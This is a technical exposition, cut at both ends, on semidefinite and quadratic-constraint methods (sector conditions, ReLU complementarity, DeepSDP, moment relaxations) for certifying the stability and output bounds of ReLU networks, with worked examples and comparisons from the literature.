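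With several neurons, a certificate can also use the pairwise constraint (yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(xⱼ − xᵢ). If both neurons have gain k and their inputs differ by d, this becomes k²d² ≤ kd², which holds for k in [0,1]. The constraint excludes some unequal gains. For example, a neuron with input 1 and gain 1 has output 1, and a neuron with input 2 and gain 0 has output 0, which violates the constraint because the output falls as the input rises. With pairwise constraints, only substituting one common gain for all neurons always remains valid.

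Control theory has a larger family of constraints for slope-restricted functions, named after Zames and Falb. If a function has slope between 0 and 1, then y and x − y both never decrease as x increases. The neurons' values of y and their values of x − y are therefore in the same order, and multiplying two lists in matching order gives a sum at least as large as any other pairing. Vahedi Noori and colleagues write the resulting constraints with a matrix Q. In the notation used here they are

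yᵀQ(x − y) ≥ 0,

for every Q whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose row sums and column sums are all zero or positive. A diagonal Q gives a weighted sum of sector conditions, and the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gives the pairwise constraint. For a common gain, the left-hand side is k(1 − k)·xᵀQx. The conditions on Q make xᵀQx nonnegative for every x, so every common gain between 0 and 1 satisfies the whole family.

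The dynamic version of these constraints compares a neuron's values at different times. A longer horizon lets a certificate use values from further back, but a constant gain satisfies the constraints for every horizon.

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, compare these slope-based constraints with ReLU-specific ones on a loop that we can write as

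x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 2αy(t) − 0.92αy(t−1),  y(t) = max(0, x(t)).

The constraints are compared by the largest α for which they can prove stability. For the dynamic slope-based constraints, this value is 0.6500, 0.9094, 0.9109 and 0.9109 at horizons 1 to 4. If we replace the ReLU by y = x, which also satisfies these constraints, the loop has the characteristic polynomial z² + (2α − 0.5)z + 0.92α. The product of its roots is 0.92α, so the loop is not stable once α reaches 1/0.92, or about 1.087. No slope-based certificate can therefore go beyond that value at any horizon. The ReLU-specific constraints reach 221 at horizon 4.

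Unlike the third-order loop, this one is easy to analyze by hand. Suppose α ≥ 0. While x(t) is positive, x(t+1) is at most half of x(t), because the terms in y can only reduce it. Once x(t) is zero or negative, y(t) = 0 and x(t+1) is again zero or negative. The neuron then stays off, and after one more step x halves each time. The ReLU loop is therefore stable for every α ≥ 0, but the slope-based constraints cannot prove this above α = 1.087. The hand proof uses y ≥ 0 at every step, which no linear gain y = kx with k > 0 satisfies for all x.

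Linear gains also explain a limit in a second experiment. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gain from disturbance to output of a small recurrent network with two ReLUs. This gain is the largest possible ratio of output signal size to disturbance size. The dynamic slope-based constraints give upper bounds of 14.22, 1.787, 1.698 and 1.698 for horizons 0 to 3. Replacing both ReLUs with y = x leaves a linear system whose gain, the peak of its frequency response, is also about 1.698. Slope-based proofs therefore cannot bring the bound below this value, even with longer horizons. The ReLU-specific constraints reduce it to 1.136 at horizon 3.

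Multiplying sign constraints from different neurons or times gives quadratic constraints that exclude every linear gain. For example, yᵢyⱼ ≥ 0 fails for a common gain k > 0 when xᵢ and xⱼ have opposite signs.

Passing the test with every common gain does not guarantee stability for every slope-restricted function. Kalman conjectured that it would. In discrete time the conjecture is true for first-order systems, but *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* cites second-order counterexamples. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (2018) calls the gain at which the linear loop first becomes unstable the Nyquist value, and states that staying below it does not guarantee stability. The constraints may also fail to certify slopes well below the Nyquist value. *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (2017) gives second-order examples in which the largest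 slope these multipliers could certify is about 40% of that value.

### When the sector condition is the better choice

A sector [0, 1] certificate covers ReLU, the hyperbolic tangent, and leaky ReLU with a slope between 0 and 1 for negative x, because all three lie in that sector. This generality is an advantage for some purposes. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses one sector formulation for controllers with either tanh or ReLU. It combines the sector condition with a quadratic Lyapunov function through the S-procedure to obtain a matrix inequality in which only the sector bounds depend on the activation function.

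The exact description lacks this generality. Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2023) point out in *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* that many common functions satisfy sector and slope bounds, but few apart from ReLU satisfy the complementarity equality. They accept the restriction to ReLU to get stronger results for it, and name this restriction as the main deficiency of their method.

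A sector certificate also remains valid if someone later changes the activation functions within the sector, whereas a proof from the exact description covers only ReLU. With a sector certificate, an engineer could cap each ReLU's output, round its positive outputs down, or replace some of the ReLUs with tanh without a new proof. The engineer could also delete neurons, because setting an output to zero is the linear gain k = 0.

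Biases are another reason to use a sector. Many stability proofs measure every signal from its value at rest. Suppose a neuron has the input x = 1 at rest, and write d for the change in x and e for the change in y. Then

e = max(0, 1 + d) − 1 = max(−1, d).

At d = −2 the output changes by −1, which is neither 0 nor d, so e(e − d) = 0 fails but the sector condition e(e − d) ≤ 0 still holds. Fazlyab and colleagues note that any slope-restricted function, measured from any point on its graph, lies in the corresponding sector. The complementarity equality still holds, but in these variables it becomes e(e − d) + (e − d) = 0, and a certificate built only from squares and products cannot use the linear term e − d. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) derives certificates for controllers with biases by applying the sector condition to these changes. It covers networks whose neuron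 outputs feed back into their own inputs, and its guarantees hold from every starting state because the sector bounds hold for every x.

When a global sector is too loose, one can restrict x to an interval and use a narrower sector. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) prefers such local bounds for this reason. They help a great deal with tanh. If x stays between −1 and 1, then tanh(x)/x stays between 0.76 and 1, so the substitution test may use only gains in that range. For a ReLU whose input can take both signs, local bounds do not help if we measure from the origin, because the narrowest sector is still [0, 1]. They become useful when we measure from a point where the neuron is on. In the example with x = 1 at rest, e/d is at least ½ if x stays between −1 and 3.

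There are also systems for which the sector condition already gives the best possible answer for ReLU. In a positive system, the state stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Consider

ds/dt = As + By,  x = Cs,

where B and C have no negative entries and A has no negative entries off its diagonal. For nonnegative x, the sector condition means 0 ≤ y ≤ x. The state then stays nonnegative, and every entry of ds/dt is at most the corresponding entry of (A + BC)s. If the linear system with y = x is stable, some weighted sum of the state variables, with positive weights, decreases along every trajectory. Stability for the single gain k = 1 is therefore enough to prove stability for every function in the sector. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, use this theorem, a version of Aizerman's conjecture that is true for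 positive systems, to check neural-network controllers.

In a positive system that starts from a nonnegative state, x is never negative, so a ReLU acts as y = x. If the loop with y = x is unstable, the ReLU loop is too, and the substitution test gives no false alarms. One of the eight examples of Richardson and colleagues is a positive system with five ReLUs. They scale the ReLU outputs by a common factor and ask how large that factor can be with the loop still stable. All seven criteria they compare, from the circle criterion with 20 decision variables to a Zames–Falb method with 100, give 2.0221, which is the linear limit.

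Montazeri Hedesh and Siami apply the same theorem to a whole network without biases, treating it as one function in a sector. For a ReLU network, they compute the bounds by replacing every weight with its absolute value and then multiplying the weight matrices. These bounds can be loose because they ignore cancellation between positive and negative weights, but checking stability takes only a few matrix products and an eigenvalue computation. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) tightens the bounds layer by layer for trajectories that stay in a limited region. In its numerical examples, sector-based methods certified larger sets of safe starting states than an earlier method based on integral quadratic constraints, and took less computation.

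## How the exact description enters a semidefinite certificate

Certifying a ReLU network requires knowing which inputs can occur, how each neuron's output depends on its input, and which outputs count as safe. Fazlyab and colleagues write each of these as a quadratic form and add the three matrices. They call the resulting semidefinite program DeepSDP. It applies the S-procedure with one multiplier per constraint. The choice between the exact description and the sector condition affects only the matrix for the neurons.

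### The matrix for the neurons

Take one neuron and give the product y(x − y) the multiplier λ, the constraint y − x ≥ 0 the multiplier ν, and the constraint y ≥ 0 the multiplier η. The weighted sum is

λy(x − y) + ν(y − x) + ηy.

If ν and η are nonnegative, this sum is nonnegative at every point of the ReLU graph. The first term is zero there, so λ can have either sign. For negative x the sum equals −νx, and for positive x it equals ηx.

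Twice the sum is vᵀQv, where v = (x, y, 1) and Q is the matrix

| | x | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | λ | −ν |
| **y** | λ | −2λ | ν + η |
| **1** | −ν | ν + η | 0 |

The factor of 2 appears because each off-diagonal entry contributes twice to vᵀQv. The multipliers ν and η appear only in the last row and column because their terms are linear, so they enter the quadratic form through the constant 1 in v. Deleting that row and column leaves only the multiplier λ and the complementarity equality from the exact description.

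For a layer of neurons, λ, ν and η become vectors with one entry per neuron. The matrix keeps the same pattern, with diag(λ) in place of λ, and vᵀQv is the sum of the single-neuron expressions.

### The input set and the safe set

Suppose each input coordinate uⱼ lies between lⱼ and hⱼ. With multipliers γⱼ ≥ 0, every such input satisfies

Σ γⱼ(uⱼ − lⱼ)(hⱼ − uⱼ) ≥ 0.

Twice this sum is a quadratic form in (u, 1) whose matrix P depends linearly on the γⱼ. One could also multiply bounds on different coordinates, for example (u₁ − l₁)(h₂ − u₂) ≥ 0, but Fazlyab and colleagues found that such products did not tighten the result.

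Other input sets need other matrices. An ellipsoid takes a single multiplier, and a polytope takes one for each pair of its faces. Fazlyab and colleagues use ellipsoids in their companion paper to handle random inputs. If u has m coordinates, mean μ and covariance Σ, then by Chebyshev's inequality

(u − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − μ) ≤ m/(1 − p)

holds with probability at least p. A certificate for this ellipsoid therefore shows that the output is safe with probability at least p. The matrix for the neurons stays the same.

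Suppose the safe set is defined by cᵀf(u) ≤ d. Then 2(cᵀf(u) − d) is a quadratic form in (u, f(u), 1) with a matrix S, and the output is safe when this form is at most zero. A safe set with several faces needs a separate certificate for each face, and each certificate can use its own multipliers.

The input u appears in this form because some safety conditions involve both u and f(u). If the network controls a system with current state s and next state As + Bf(s), a bound on the next state involves both the network's input s and its output f(s). Fazlyab and colleagues use this to look for a set of states that the controlled system never leaves. Their controller must also respect upper and lower limits, and they write the clipping at those limits as two extra ReLU layers, so the same certificate covers it.

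### The matrix inequality and the proof of safety

The matrices P, Q and S act on different vectors. To add them, we express everything in terms of z = (u, y, 1). For a network with one hidden layer,

x = Wu + b,  f(u) = Vy + a.

The vector (x, y, 1) is then Ez, where the matrix E has the block rows (W, 0, b), (0, I, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Substituting this into the neuron form gives zᵀM_mid z with M_mid = EᵀQE. The same substitution turns P into M_in and S into M_out. The weights and biases are fixed numbers in these matrices, and the multipliers still enter linearly.

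The certificate is a choice of multipliers for which

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

meaning that the sum M satisfies zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every vector z. To see why this proves safety, take any input in the allowed set, run the network and let z contain the resulting values. Then zᵀM_in z ≥ 0 because the input is in the set, and zᵀM_mid z ≥ 0 because every pair (x, y) lies on the ReLU graph. The three terms add up to at most zero, so zᵀM_out z ≤ 0, which is the safety claim.

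In S-procedure notation, the function to prove nonnegative is 2(d − cᵀf(u)), and the remainder is −zᵀMz. The program can also minimise d.

This condition is also why the input box needs a quadratic constraint. With only the linear inequalities uⱼ ≥ lⱼ and uⱼ ≤ hⱼ, no term in the sum would contain uⱼ², because the neuron matrix has a zero in its x–x position. The diagonal entry of M for uⱼ would then be zero, and a negative semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row. Every product of uⱼ with a neuron output would therefore have to cancel. The term −γⱼuⱼ² from the quadratic constraint removes this restriction.

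For a deeper network, z contains u, the outputs of all the hidden layers and the constant 1. The condition and the proof do not change. The input xᵏ of a neuron in layer k depends on the outputs of layer k − 1, so the neuron's constraints multiply variables only within one layer or between neighbouring layers, and most entries of M are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) starts from DeepSDP and exploits sparsity of this kind to make larger networks tractable.

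### What changes for the sector condition

A sector certificate uses the same matrices but allows fewer choices of multipliers. The sector condition is the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0, so λ must be nonnegative. It omits the sign constraints, so ν and η are zero.

| Description | λ | ν | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact description | any sign | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 |
| Complementarity equality alone | any sign | 0 | 0 |
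| Sector condition with the sign constraints | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 |
| Sector condition alone | ≥ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every sector certificate is also a certificate for the exact description, so the exact description never gives a worse bound. For n neurons, the exact description has 3n multipliers and the sector condition has n, but M stays the same size. Allowing negative λ enlarges the search space, though a good certificate may never need a negative λ.

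The version in the third row of the table appears in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* by Azuma, Kim and Yamashita. They state the equality but restrict λ to nonnegative values in the neuron matrix. Their certificate therefore uses the sector inequality and the sign constraints, which together admit the same input–output pairs as the exact description. They also reverse the signs of all the matrices, so their condition is ⪰ 0.

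A sector certificate can still contain linear terms in y. If a neuron has input x = Wu + b, the product λy(x − y) includes the linear term λby. But λ also scales the quadratic terms λy(Wu) and −λy², so the linear term cannot be adjusted separately. With the exact description, the multipliers ν and η add linear terms without adding quadratic ones.

### Bounds on the absolute value, worked by hand

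Take the earlier network for the absolute value,

f(u) = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u),  −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

The network has neuron inputs x₁ = u and x₂ = −u and no biases. Its output, f(u) = y₁ + y₂, ranges from 0 to 1.

For the upper bound, start with a single neuron whose input x lies between −1 and 1. Expanding the right-hand side confirms that

2(1 + x − 2y) = (1 + x − 2y)² + (1 − x²) + 4y(x − y).

The first term on the right is a square, the second is nonnegative because of the bound on x, and the third is nonnegative by the sector condition. Therefore y ≤ (1 + x)/2. Adding the inequalities for x = u and x = −u gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. The proof uses neither the sign constraints nor the equality.

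To put this in DeepSDP form, add the two identities and divide by 4:

1 − y₁ − y₂ = ¼(1 + u − 2y₁)² + ¼(1 − u − 2y₂)² + ½(1 − u²) + y₁(u − y₁) + y₂(−u − y₂).

The multipliers are γ = ½ for the input and λ = 1 for each neuron, with ν = η = 0 and d = 1. The matrix M is

| | u | y₁ | y₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **y₁** | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| **y₂** | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

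The input matrix contributes −1 in the top left corner and +1 in the bottom right. The neurons contribute the −2s on the diagonal and the entries for the products of u with y₁ and y₂. The safety matrix contributes the 1s in the last row and column and −2 in the bottom right corner, which brings that entry to −1. By the identity, zᵀMz = −½[(1 + u − 2y₁)² + (1 − u − 2y₂)²], so M is negative semidefinite.

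For the lower bound, the claim y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0 becomes −y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0, with d = 0. With η = 1 for each neuron and every other multiplier zero, the neuron terms sum to y₁ + y₂, which cancels −y₁ − y₂. M is then the zero matrix, which is negative semidefinite. The proof doesn't use the input bound, so it holds for every u.

Certificates are often not unique. Here, one could also set ν = 1 for each neuron and η = 0, because y₁ ≥ u and y₂ ≥ −u add up to y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0. Any mixture of the two sets of multipliers works too.

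The sector condition gives a weaker lower bound. A companion to the first identity is

2(1 − x + 2y) = (1 − x + 2y)² + (1 − x²) + 4y(x − y),

which proves y ≥ (x − 1)/2. Adding it for the two neurons gives y₁ + y₂ ≥ −1. No sector certificate can improve on this, because the gains 1 and 0 from the substitution test give the output −1 at u = −1. The exact description therefore gives the true range [0, 1], and the sector condition gives [−1, 1].

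In this example, the whole improvement over the sector condition comes from the sign constraints. The gains 1 and 0 also satisfy the equality, so the equality alone gives the same lower bound as the sector condition, −1.

### Constraints that couple pairs of neurons

DeepSDP can also include the pairwise slope constraint. For neurons i and j it adds the term

λᵢⱼ(yⱼ − yᵢ)((xⱼ − xᵢ) − (yⱼ − yᵢ)),  λᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

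The constraints on pairs of neurons replace diag(λ) in the matrix Q with diag(λ) + T. Each pair (i, j) adds λᵢⱼ to entries (i, i) and (j, j) of T and −λᵢⱼ to entries (i, j) and (j, i). The two neurons can be in different layers, because the constraint holds for any two points on the ReLU graph.

The exact description leaves only ReLU, so the pair constraint excludes no further input–output values. It can still help the S-procedure. Write wᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ for the slack in the constraint yᵢ ≥ xᵢ. The pair expression, without its multiplier, is then

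yᵢwⱼ + yⱼwᵢ − yᵢwᵢ − yⱼwⱼ.

The complementarity equalities make the last two products zero. The first two each multiply a sign constraint on one neuron by a sign constraint on the other. These products are nonnegative for ReLU, but the S-procedure only adds constraints and never multiplies them, so the products must be supplied as separate constraints.

Multiplying the sign constraints of a single neuron adds nothing new. The constraints y ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0 give the products y², (y − x)² and y(y − x). The first two are squares, which the remainder already covers, and the third is the complementarity product, which the exact description already includes. Ma and Sojoudi prove for multi-layer networks that adding the constraint from (y − x)² to the semidefinite relaxation only increases the computing time.

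With n neurons there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A network with 1,000 neurons has 3,000 multipliers for the exact description and 499,500 for the pairs. In their experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues found that pairs within one layer made no visible difference, pairs across layers helped, and most pairs were redundant, but they could not tell in advance which pairs would matter.

Pair constraints do not tighten the sector bound for |u|. At u = −1, the inputs are −1 and 1, and gains of 1 and 0 give outputs of −1 and 0. The outputs differ by 1 and the inputs by 2, so the pair constraint holds and the lower bound stays at −1.

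The companion paper describes the combined matrix diag(λ) + T as positive semidefinite, although it also allows λ to be negative. A program that enforces this condition excludes some multipliers that the equality permits, so anyone who implements these formulas should check the signs in the original papers.

### Neurons that are always on or always off

Bounds on u often show that some neurons cannot change state. A verifier can find many of these neurons with little computation by interval arithmetic, which passes lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. Neurons known to be fixed allow a wider choice of multipliers in the certificate.

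If a neuron is always on, then y = x and the constraint y ≥ x becomes an equality, so ν can have either sign. With the narrowed sector [1, 1], the λ term becomes −λ(y − x)², which is zero for the real neuron whatever the sign of λ. A large positive λ makes the sum very negative wherever y differs from x, so in practice the matrix inequality only has to be checked where y = x.

If a neuron is always off, then y = 0, so η can have either sign. The λ term becomes −λy². If two neurons are both always on or both always off, the pair constraint also holds with equality, so λᵢⱼ can have either sign.

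Fazlyab and colleagues call this the local version of their ReLU constraint. Their printed matrix for it omits the λ term from the y–y block. This is evidently a misprint, because their derivation includes the term, and without it a neuron that can change state would leave the product λxy, which is negative for some inputs when λ is negative.

### The moment relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues approach the same problem from the other side. They search directly for the worst-case network values.

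For one hidden layer with z = (u, y, 1), the matrix zzᵀ contains every product of two entries of z. Its last column contains u and y, because the last entry of z is 1. All the constraints on the network are therefore linear in the entries of zzᵀ.

The relaxation replaces zzᵀ with an unknown symmetric matrix G. Write G[y] for the entries in the position of y, G[uyᵀ] for those in the position of the products of u and y, and so on. For weights W and biases b, the program is to maximise cᵀG[y] subject to

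- G[y] ≥ 0 and G[y] ≥ WG[u] + b
- diag(G[yyᵀ]) = diag(WG[uyᵀ]) + b ∘ G[y]
- G[uⱼ²] ≤ (lⱼ + hⱼ)G[uⱼ] − lⱼhⱼ for each input
- G[1] = 1 and G ⪰ 0.

Here ∘ means entrywise multiplication, and G[1] is the bottom right corner. The first line contains the sign constraints, the second is the complementarity equality for every neuron, and the third is the input box, in the same quadratic form as before.

For every allowed input, the true values of the network give a matrix G = zzᵀ that satisfies all these conditions. The maximum over G is therefore at least the true maximum, so the network is safe if the maximum over G is below the safety threshold. The relaxation drops the condition that G have rank one, which would force G = zzᵀ, because rank-one matrices do not form a convex set.

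Every matrix G that satisfies the last line is the average of zzᵀ over some random vector z whose last entry is 1. The program is called a moment relaxation because the entries of G are means and means of products. The three ReLU constraints have to hold only on average. For example, let the pair (x, y) be (2, 3) or (4, 3) with equal probability. Neither point is on the ReLU graph, but x and y both have mean 3, and y² and xy both have mean 9, so the averages satisfy all three constraints.

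For deeper networks, Raghunathan and colleagues add the same ReLU constraints at each layer. They also bound the hidden outputs from below and above, with constraints of the same form as the input box. These bounds follow from the input bounds and would be unnecessary if G had rank one. In the relaxation, however, the certificates in their experiments were useless without them, with certified errors above 90%. Fazlyab and colleagues give a matrix for the same kind of bound, so DeepSDP can include it.

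### Why the two programs are dual

In a dual pair of optimisation problems, each constraint of one problem has a multiplier in the other. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita show in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* that DeepSDP is the dual of the moment relaxation with the same constraints.

| In the moment relaxation | In DeepSDP |
|---|---|
| Complementarity equality | λ |
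| G[y] ≥ WG[u] + b | ν ≥ 0 |
| G[y] ≥ 0 | η ≥ 0 |
| Input box | γ ≥ 0 |
| G[1] = 1 | the bound d |
| G ⪰ 0 | M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0 |

The link between them is the safety proof with zzᵀ replaced by G. For two symmetric matrices, let ⟨M, G⟩ be the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. When G = zzᵀ, this is zᵀMz. Now take any G that satisfies the moment relaxation and any multipliers that satisfy DeepSDP. Then ⟨M_in, G⟩ and ⟨M_mid, G⟩ are nonnegative, because G satisfies the input and ReLU constraints. The sum ⟨M_in + M_mid + M_out, G⟩ is at most zero, because one matrix is negative semidefinite and the other positive semidefinite. It follows that

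⟨M_out, G⟩ = 2(cᵀG[y] + cᵀa − d) ≤ 0,

where a is the output bias and c has been carried through the output weights. Apart from the constant cᵀa, which the moment program above leaves out, every value of the relaxation is at most every bound d that DeepSDP can prove.

 For an output of the form f(u) = cᵀy, such as |u| in the example, the inequality is simply cᵀG[y] ≤ d.

The optimal values of the two programs can differ. According to Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, they are equal if both programs have optimal solutions and the set of optimal multipliers is bounded. Either program then gives the same bound.

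Restricting the multipliers in the certificate loosens the constraints in the matching moment relaxation. A sector certificate has λ ≥ 0 and ν = η = 0, so its relaxation drops the first line of constraints on G and requires only that, for each neuron, the mean of y² be at most the mean of xy.

The lower bound for |u| shows how a matrix G can rule out certificates. With u = −1, y₁ = −1 and y₂ = 0, the matrix G = zzᵀ satisfies the relaxed sector constraints and gives the output −1, so no sector multipliers can prove a lower bound above −1. This G has rank one and corresponds to the same failure as the substitution test with gains 1 and 0.

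A matrix G of higher rank can rule out a certificate even when the claim follows from the constraints. In Pólik and Terlaky's example, the constraints a² ≥ 1, b² ≥ 1, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 imply ab ≥ 1, but the S-procedure cannot prove it. Let (a, b) be (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. Then a and b each have mean 0 and mean square 1, so the averages satisfy every constraint, but the mean of ab is −1.

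Published versions of the two programs often include different constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues report tighter bounds from DeepSDP than from the 2018 relaxation, especially for deeper networks. This difference is probably due to the pair constraints, which the 2018 relaxation lacks.

### Which program to solve

If a solver stops early, any multipliers it has found that satisfy the DeepSDP condition still prove their bound d, even if a better bound exists. An unfinished solution G of the moment relaxation, however, may give a value below the true maximum, so that value cannot be used to prove safety.

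Multipliers can be useful even when they miss the matrix inequality slightly. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of M is some δ > 0. Then zᵀMz ≤ δ‖z‖² for every z. If bounds on the inputs and neurons show that ‖z‖² never exceeds R, the safety proof still gives

cᵀf(u) ≤ d + δR/2.

One can therefore drop the matrix inequality and minimise the right-hand side subject only to the sign conditions on the multipliers. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* takes a similar approach, using a maximum-eigenvalue form of the dual. Its solver computes the search directions with forward and backward passes through the network, so each step takes about as much computation as a fixed number of such passes. More recently, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) used semidefinite relaxations to tighten a faster method that passes linear bounds through the layers, on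 models with up to about 65,000 neurons.

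## What the equality and the sign constraints each contribute to a bound

For a single neuron whose input lies between l and h, we can draw the pairs (x, y) of mean input and mean output that the moment relaxation allows. Every matrix G in the relaxation holds averages over some random vector, so we write X and Y for the neuron's random input and output, x and y for their means, and E for the average.

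### The region for one neuron

The sector condition has to hold only on average, so it becomes E[Y²] ≤ E[XY]. Multiplying by 4 and completing the square turns this into

E[(2Y − X)²] ≤ E[X²].

The square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the square, so (2y − x)² ≤ E[X²]. The input box gives E[X²] ≤ (l + h)x − lh. Combining the two and rearranging,

y(y − x) ≤ (h − x)(x − l)/4.

If the sector condition held at every value of (X, Y) and X were fixed, the right-hand side would be zero. Averaging adds the term (h − x)(x − l)/4, which is zero at x = l and x = h and largest midway between them.

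Every pair that satisfies this inequality occurs. Let X take only the values l and h and have mean x, and let Y = y + (X − x)/2. Then 2Y − X is the constant 2y − x, and the averaged sector condition holds.

The complementarity equality requires E[Y²] = E[XY], or equivalently E[(2Y − X)²] = E[X²]. In the relaxation, this equality alone gives the same region as the sector condition. Given X and Y that satisfy the sector condition, we can add independent, zero-mean noise to Y until E[(2Y − X)²] rises to E[X²]. The noise leaves x, y and E[X²] unchanged.

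Solving the inequality for y gives the two edges of the region,

y = (x ± √((l + h)x − lh))/2.

The sign constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are linear, so they apply directly to the means. The number under the root is at least x², which puts the lower edge below both of these lines. Adding the sign constraints therefore replaces the lower edge of the region with the ReLU graph. The upper edge stays the same and comes entirely from the quadratic constraint and the input box.

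In an upper bound on a quantity such as y₁ − y₂, the quadratic constraint limits how large y₁ can be, and the sign constraints limit how small y₂ can be.

### An interval centred on zero

With l = −1 and h = 1, the root equals 1 for every x, so the edges are the straight lines y = (x − 1)/2 and y = (x + 1)/2.

| Constraints | Corners of the region | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Sector condition, or equality alone | (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) | 2 |
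| With y ≥ 0 | (−1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) | 1 |
| With y ≥ x | (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (1, 1) | 1 |
| With both sign constraints | (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) | ½ |

The last triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU graph on this interval, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron could leave a smaller region. The parallelogram in the first row is likewise the convex hull of the double wedge between x = −1 and x = 1. In both cases the relaxation adds only the points that convexity requires. The parallelogram has four times the area of the triangle because the sector condition admits points that ReLU does not.

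### Other intervals

If l + h is not zero, the upper edge is curved. For l = −1 and h = 3, it is y = (x + √(2x + 3))/2. This curve meets the ReLU graph at both ends of the interval and lies above the chord between those two points.

| x | ReLU | Chord | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The chord is the upper side of the triangle relaxation, a standard linear relaxation that keeps the two sign constraints and adds

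y ≤ h(x − l)/(h − l)

for a neuron with l < 0 < h. So the exact description, once relaxed, can be looser than three linear inequalities. The largest gap between the curve and the chord is (l + h)²/(8(h − l)), which is 0.125 in this example. By area, the sector condition leaves about 8.67, the exact description 1.83 and the triangle 1.5.

The relaxation is also loose for neurons that never switch. If x lies between 1 and 3, the neuron computes y = x, but at x = 2 the relaxation allows y up to about 2.12, so a verifier has to impose y = x separately.

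Looseness inside the interval need not affect the largest possible output. On [−1, 3] the upper edge rises all the way to (3, 3), so the relaxation gives the correct maximum of 3. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita prove that DeepSDP bounds the output of a single neuron exactly when the midpoint of the interval, after adding the bias, is at least zero. The formula for the edge gives a little more. With h positive, the maximum is exact as long as l ≥ −3h. Beyond that, the curve peaks before it reaches x = h, and the bound becomes

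(h − l)²/(8|l + h|).

On [−5, 1], for example, the bound is 9/8, although the output never exceeds 1.

This example also casts doubt on a second theorem in the same paper, which states that the relaxation is exact for any network with one hidden layer if the input set is a ball. In one dimension a ball is an interval, and [−5, 1] is a counterexample. The proof expresses the best inputs as a combination of the neuron outputs. It probably goes wrong when it treats the coefficients as constants, because they depend on those outputs.

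### Against the triangle relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues observe that the linear relaxation is tighter for one ReLU in isolation, and the semidefinite one for several. Their illustration has two inputs between −ε and ε and the output

f = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) + ReLU(u₁ − u₂),

whose true maximum is 2ε. The two neuron inputs each range from −2ε to 2ε, so the chords give yᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + 2ε)/2. Adding them gives f ≤ u₁ + 2ε, and the linear bound is 3ε.

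The semidefinite bound starts from the same inequality as before, yᵢ ≤ (xᵢ + √E[Xᵢ²])/2. But now the two averages are linked, because

E[X₁²] + E[X₂²] = 2E[U₁²] + 2E[U₂²] ≤ 4ε².

The two quantities under the square roots cannot both be as large as 4ε², but using both chords treats them as if they were. The roots add up to at most 2√2·ε, and the bound is (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε.

This advantage grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues analyze a network that sums the outputs of m neurons, with d inputs between −1 and 1 and every weight drawn at random from {−1, 1}. They prove that the linear bound is at least md/2 and that, with high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the linear bound grows like d² and the semidefinite bound like d^1.5. Their proof uses the complementarity equality only to bound the sum of the E[Yᵢ²] from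 above and never uses the sign constraints, so the sector condition alone would give the same result.

Having several neurons does not always favour the semidefinite program, though. Take

f = ⅓ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u),  −1 ≤ u ≤ 3,

which has a maximum of 1, attained at both ends. The chords are ¾(u + 1) for the first neuron and (3 − u)/4 for the second, and they combine to exactly 1 for every u. The exact description gives

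f ≤ −u/3 + ⅔√(2u + 3),

which peaks at 7/6 when u = ½. The relaxation attains this value with both sign constraints and both equalities satisfied, so here the linear program wins.

The comparison has been more one-sided on trained networks. Raghunathan and colleagues tested both methods on three networks, using 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images that each method failed to certify, next to the percentage that an attack caused the network to misclassify.

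| How the network was trained | Attack | Linear | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty on its gradient | 15 | 97 | 20 |
| For the linear relaxation | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Against attacks | 9 | 100 | 18 |

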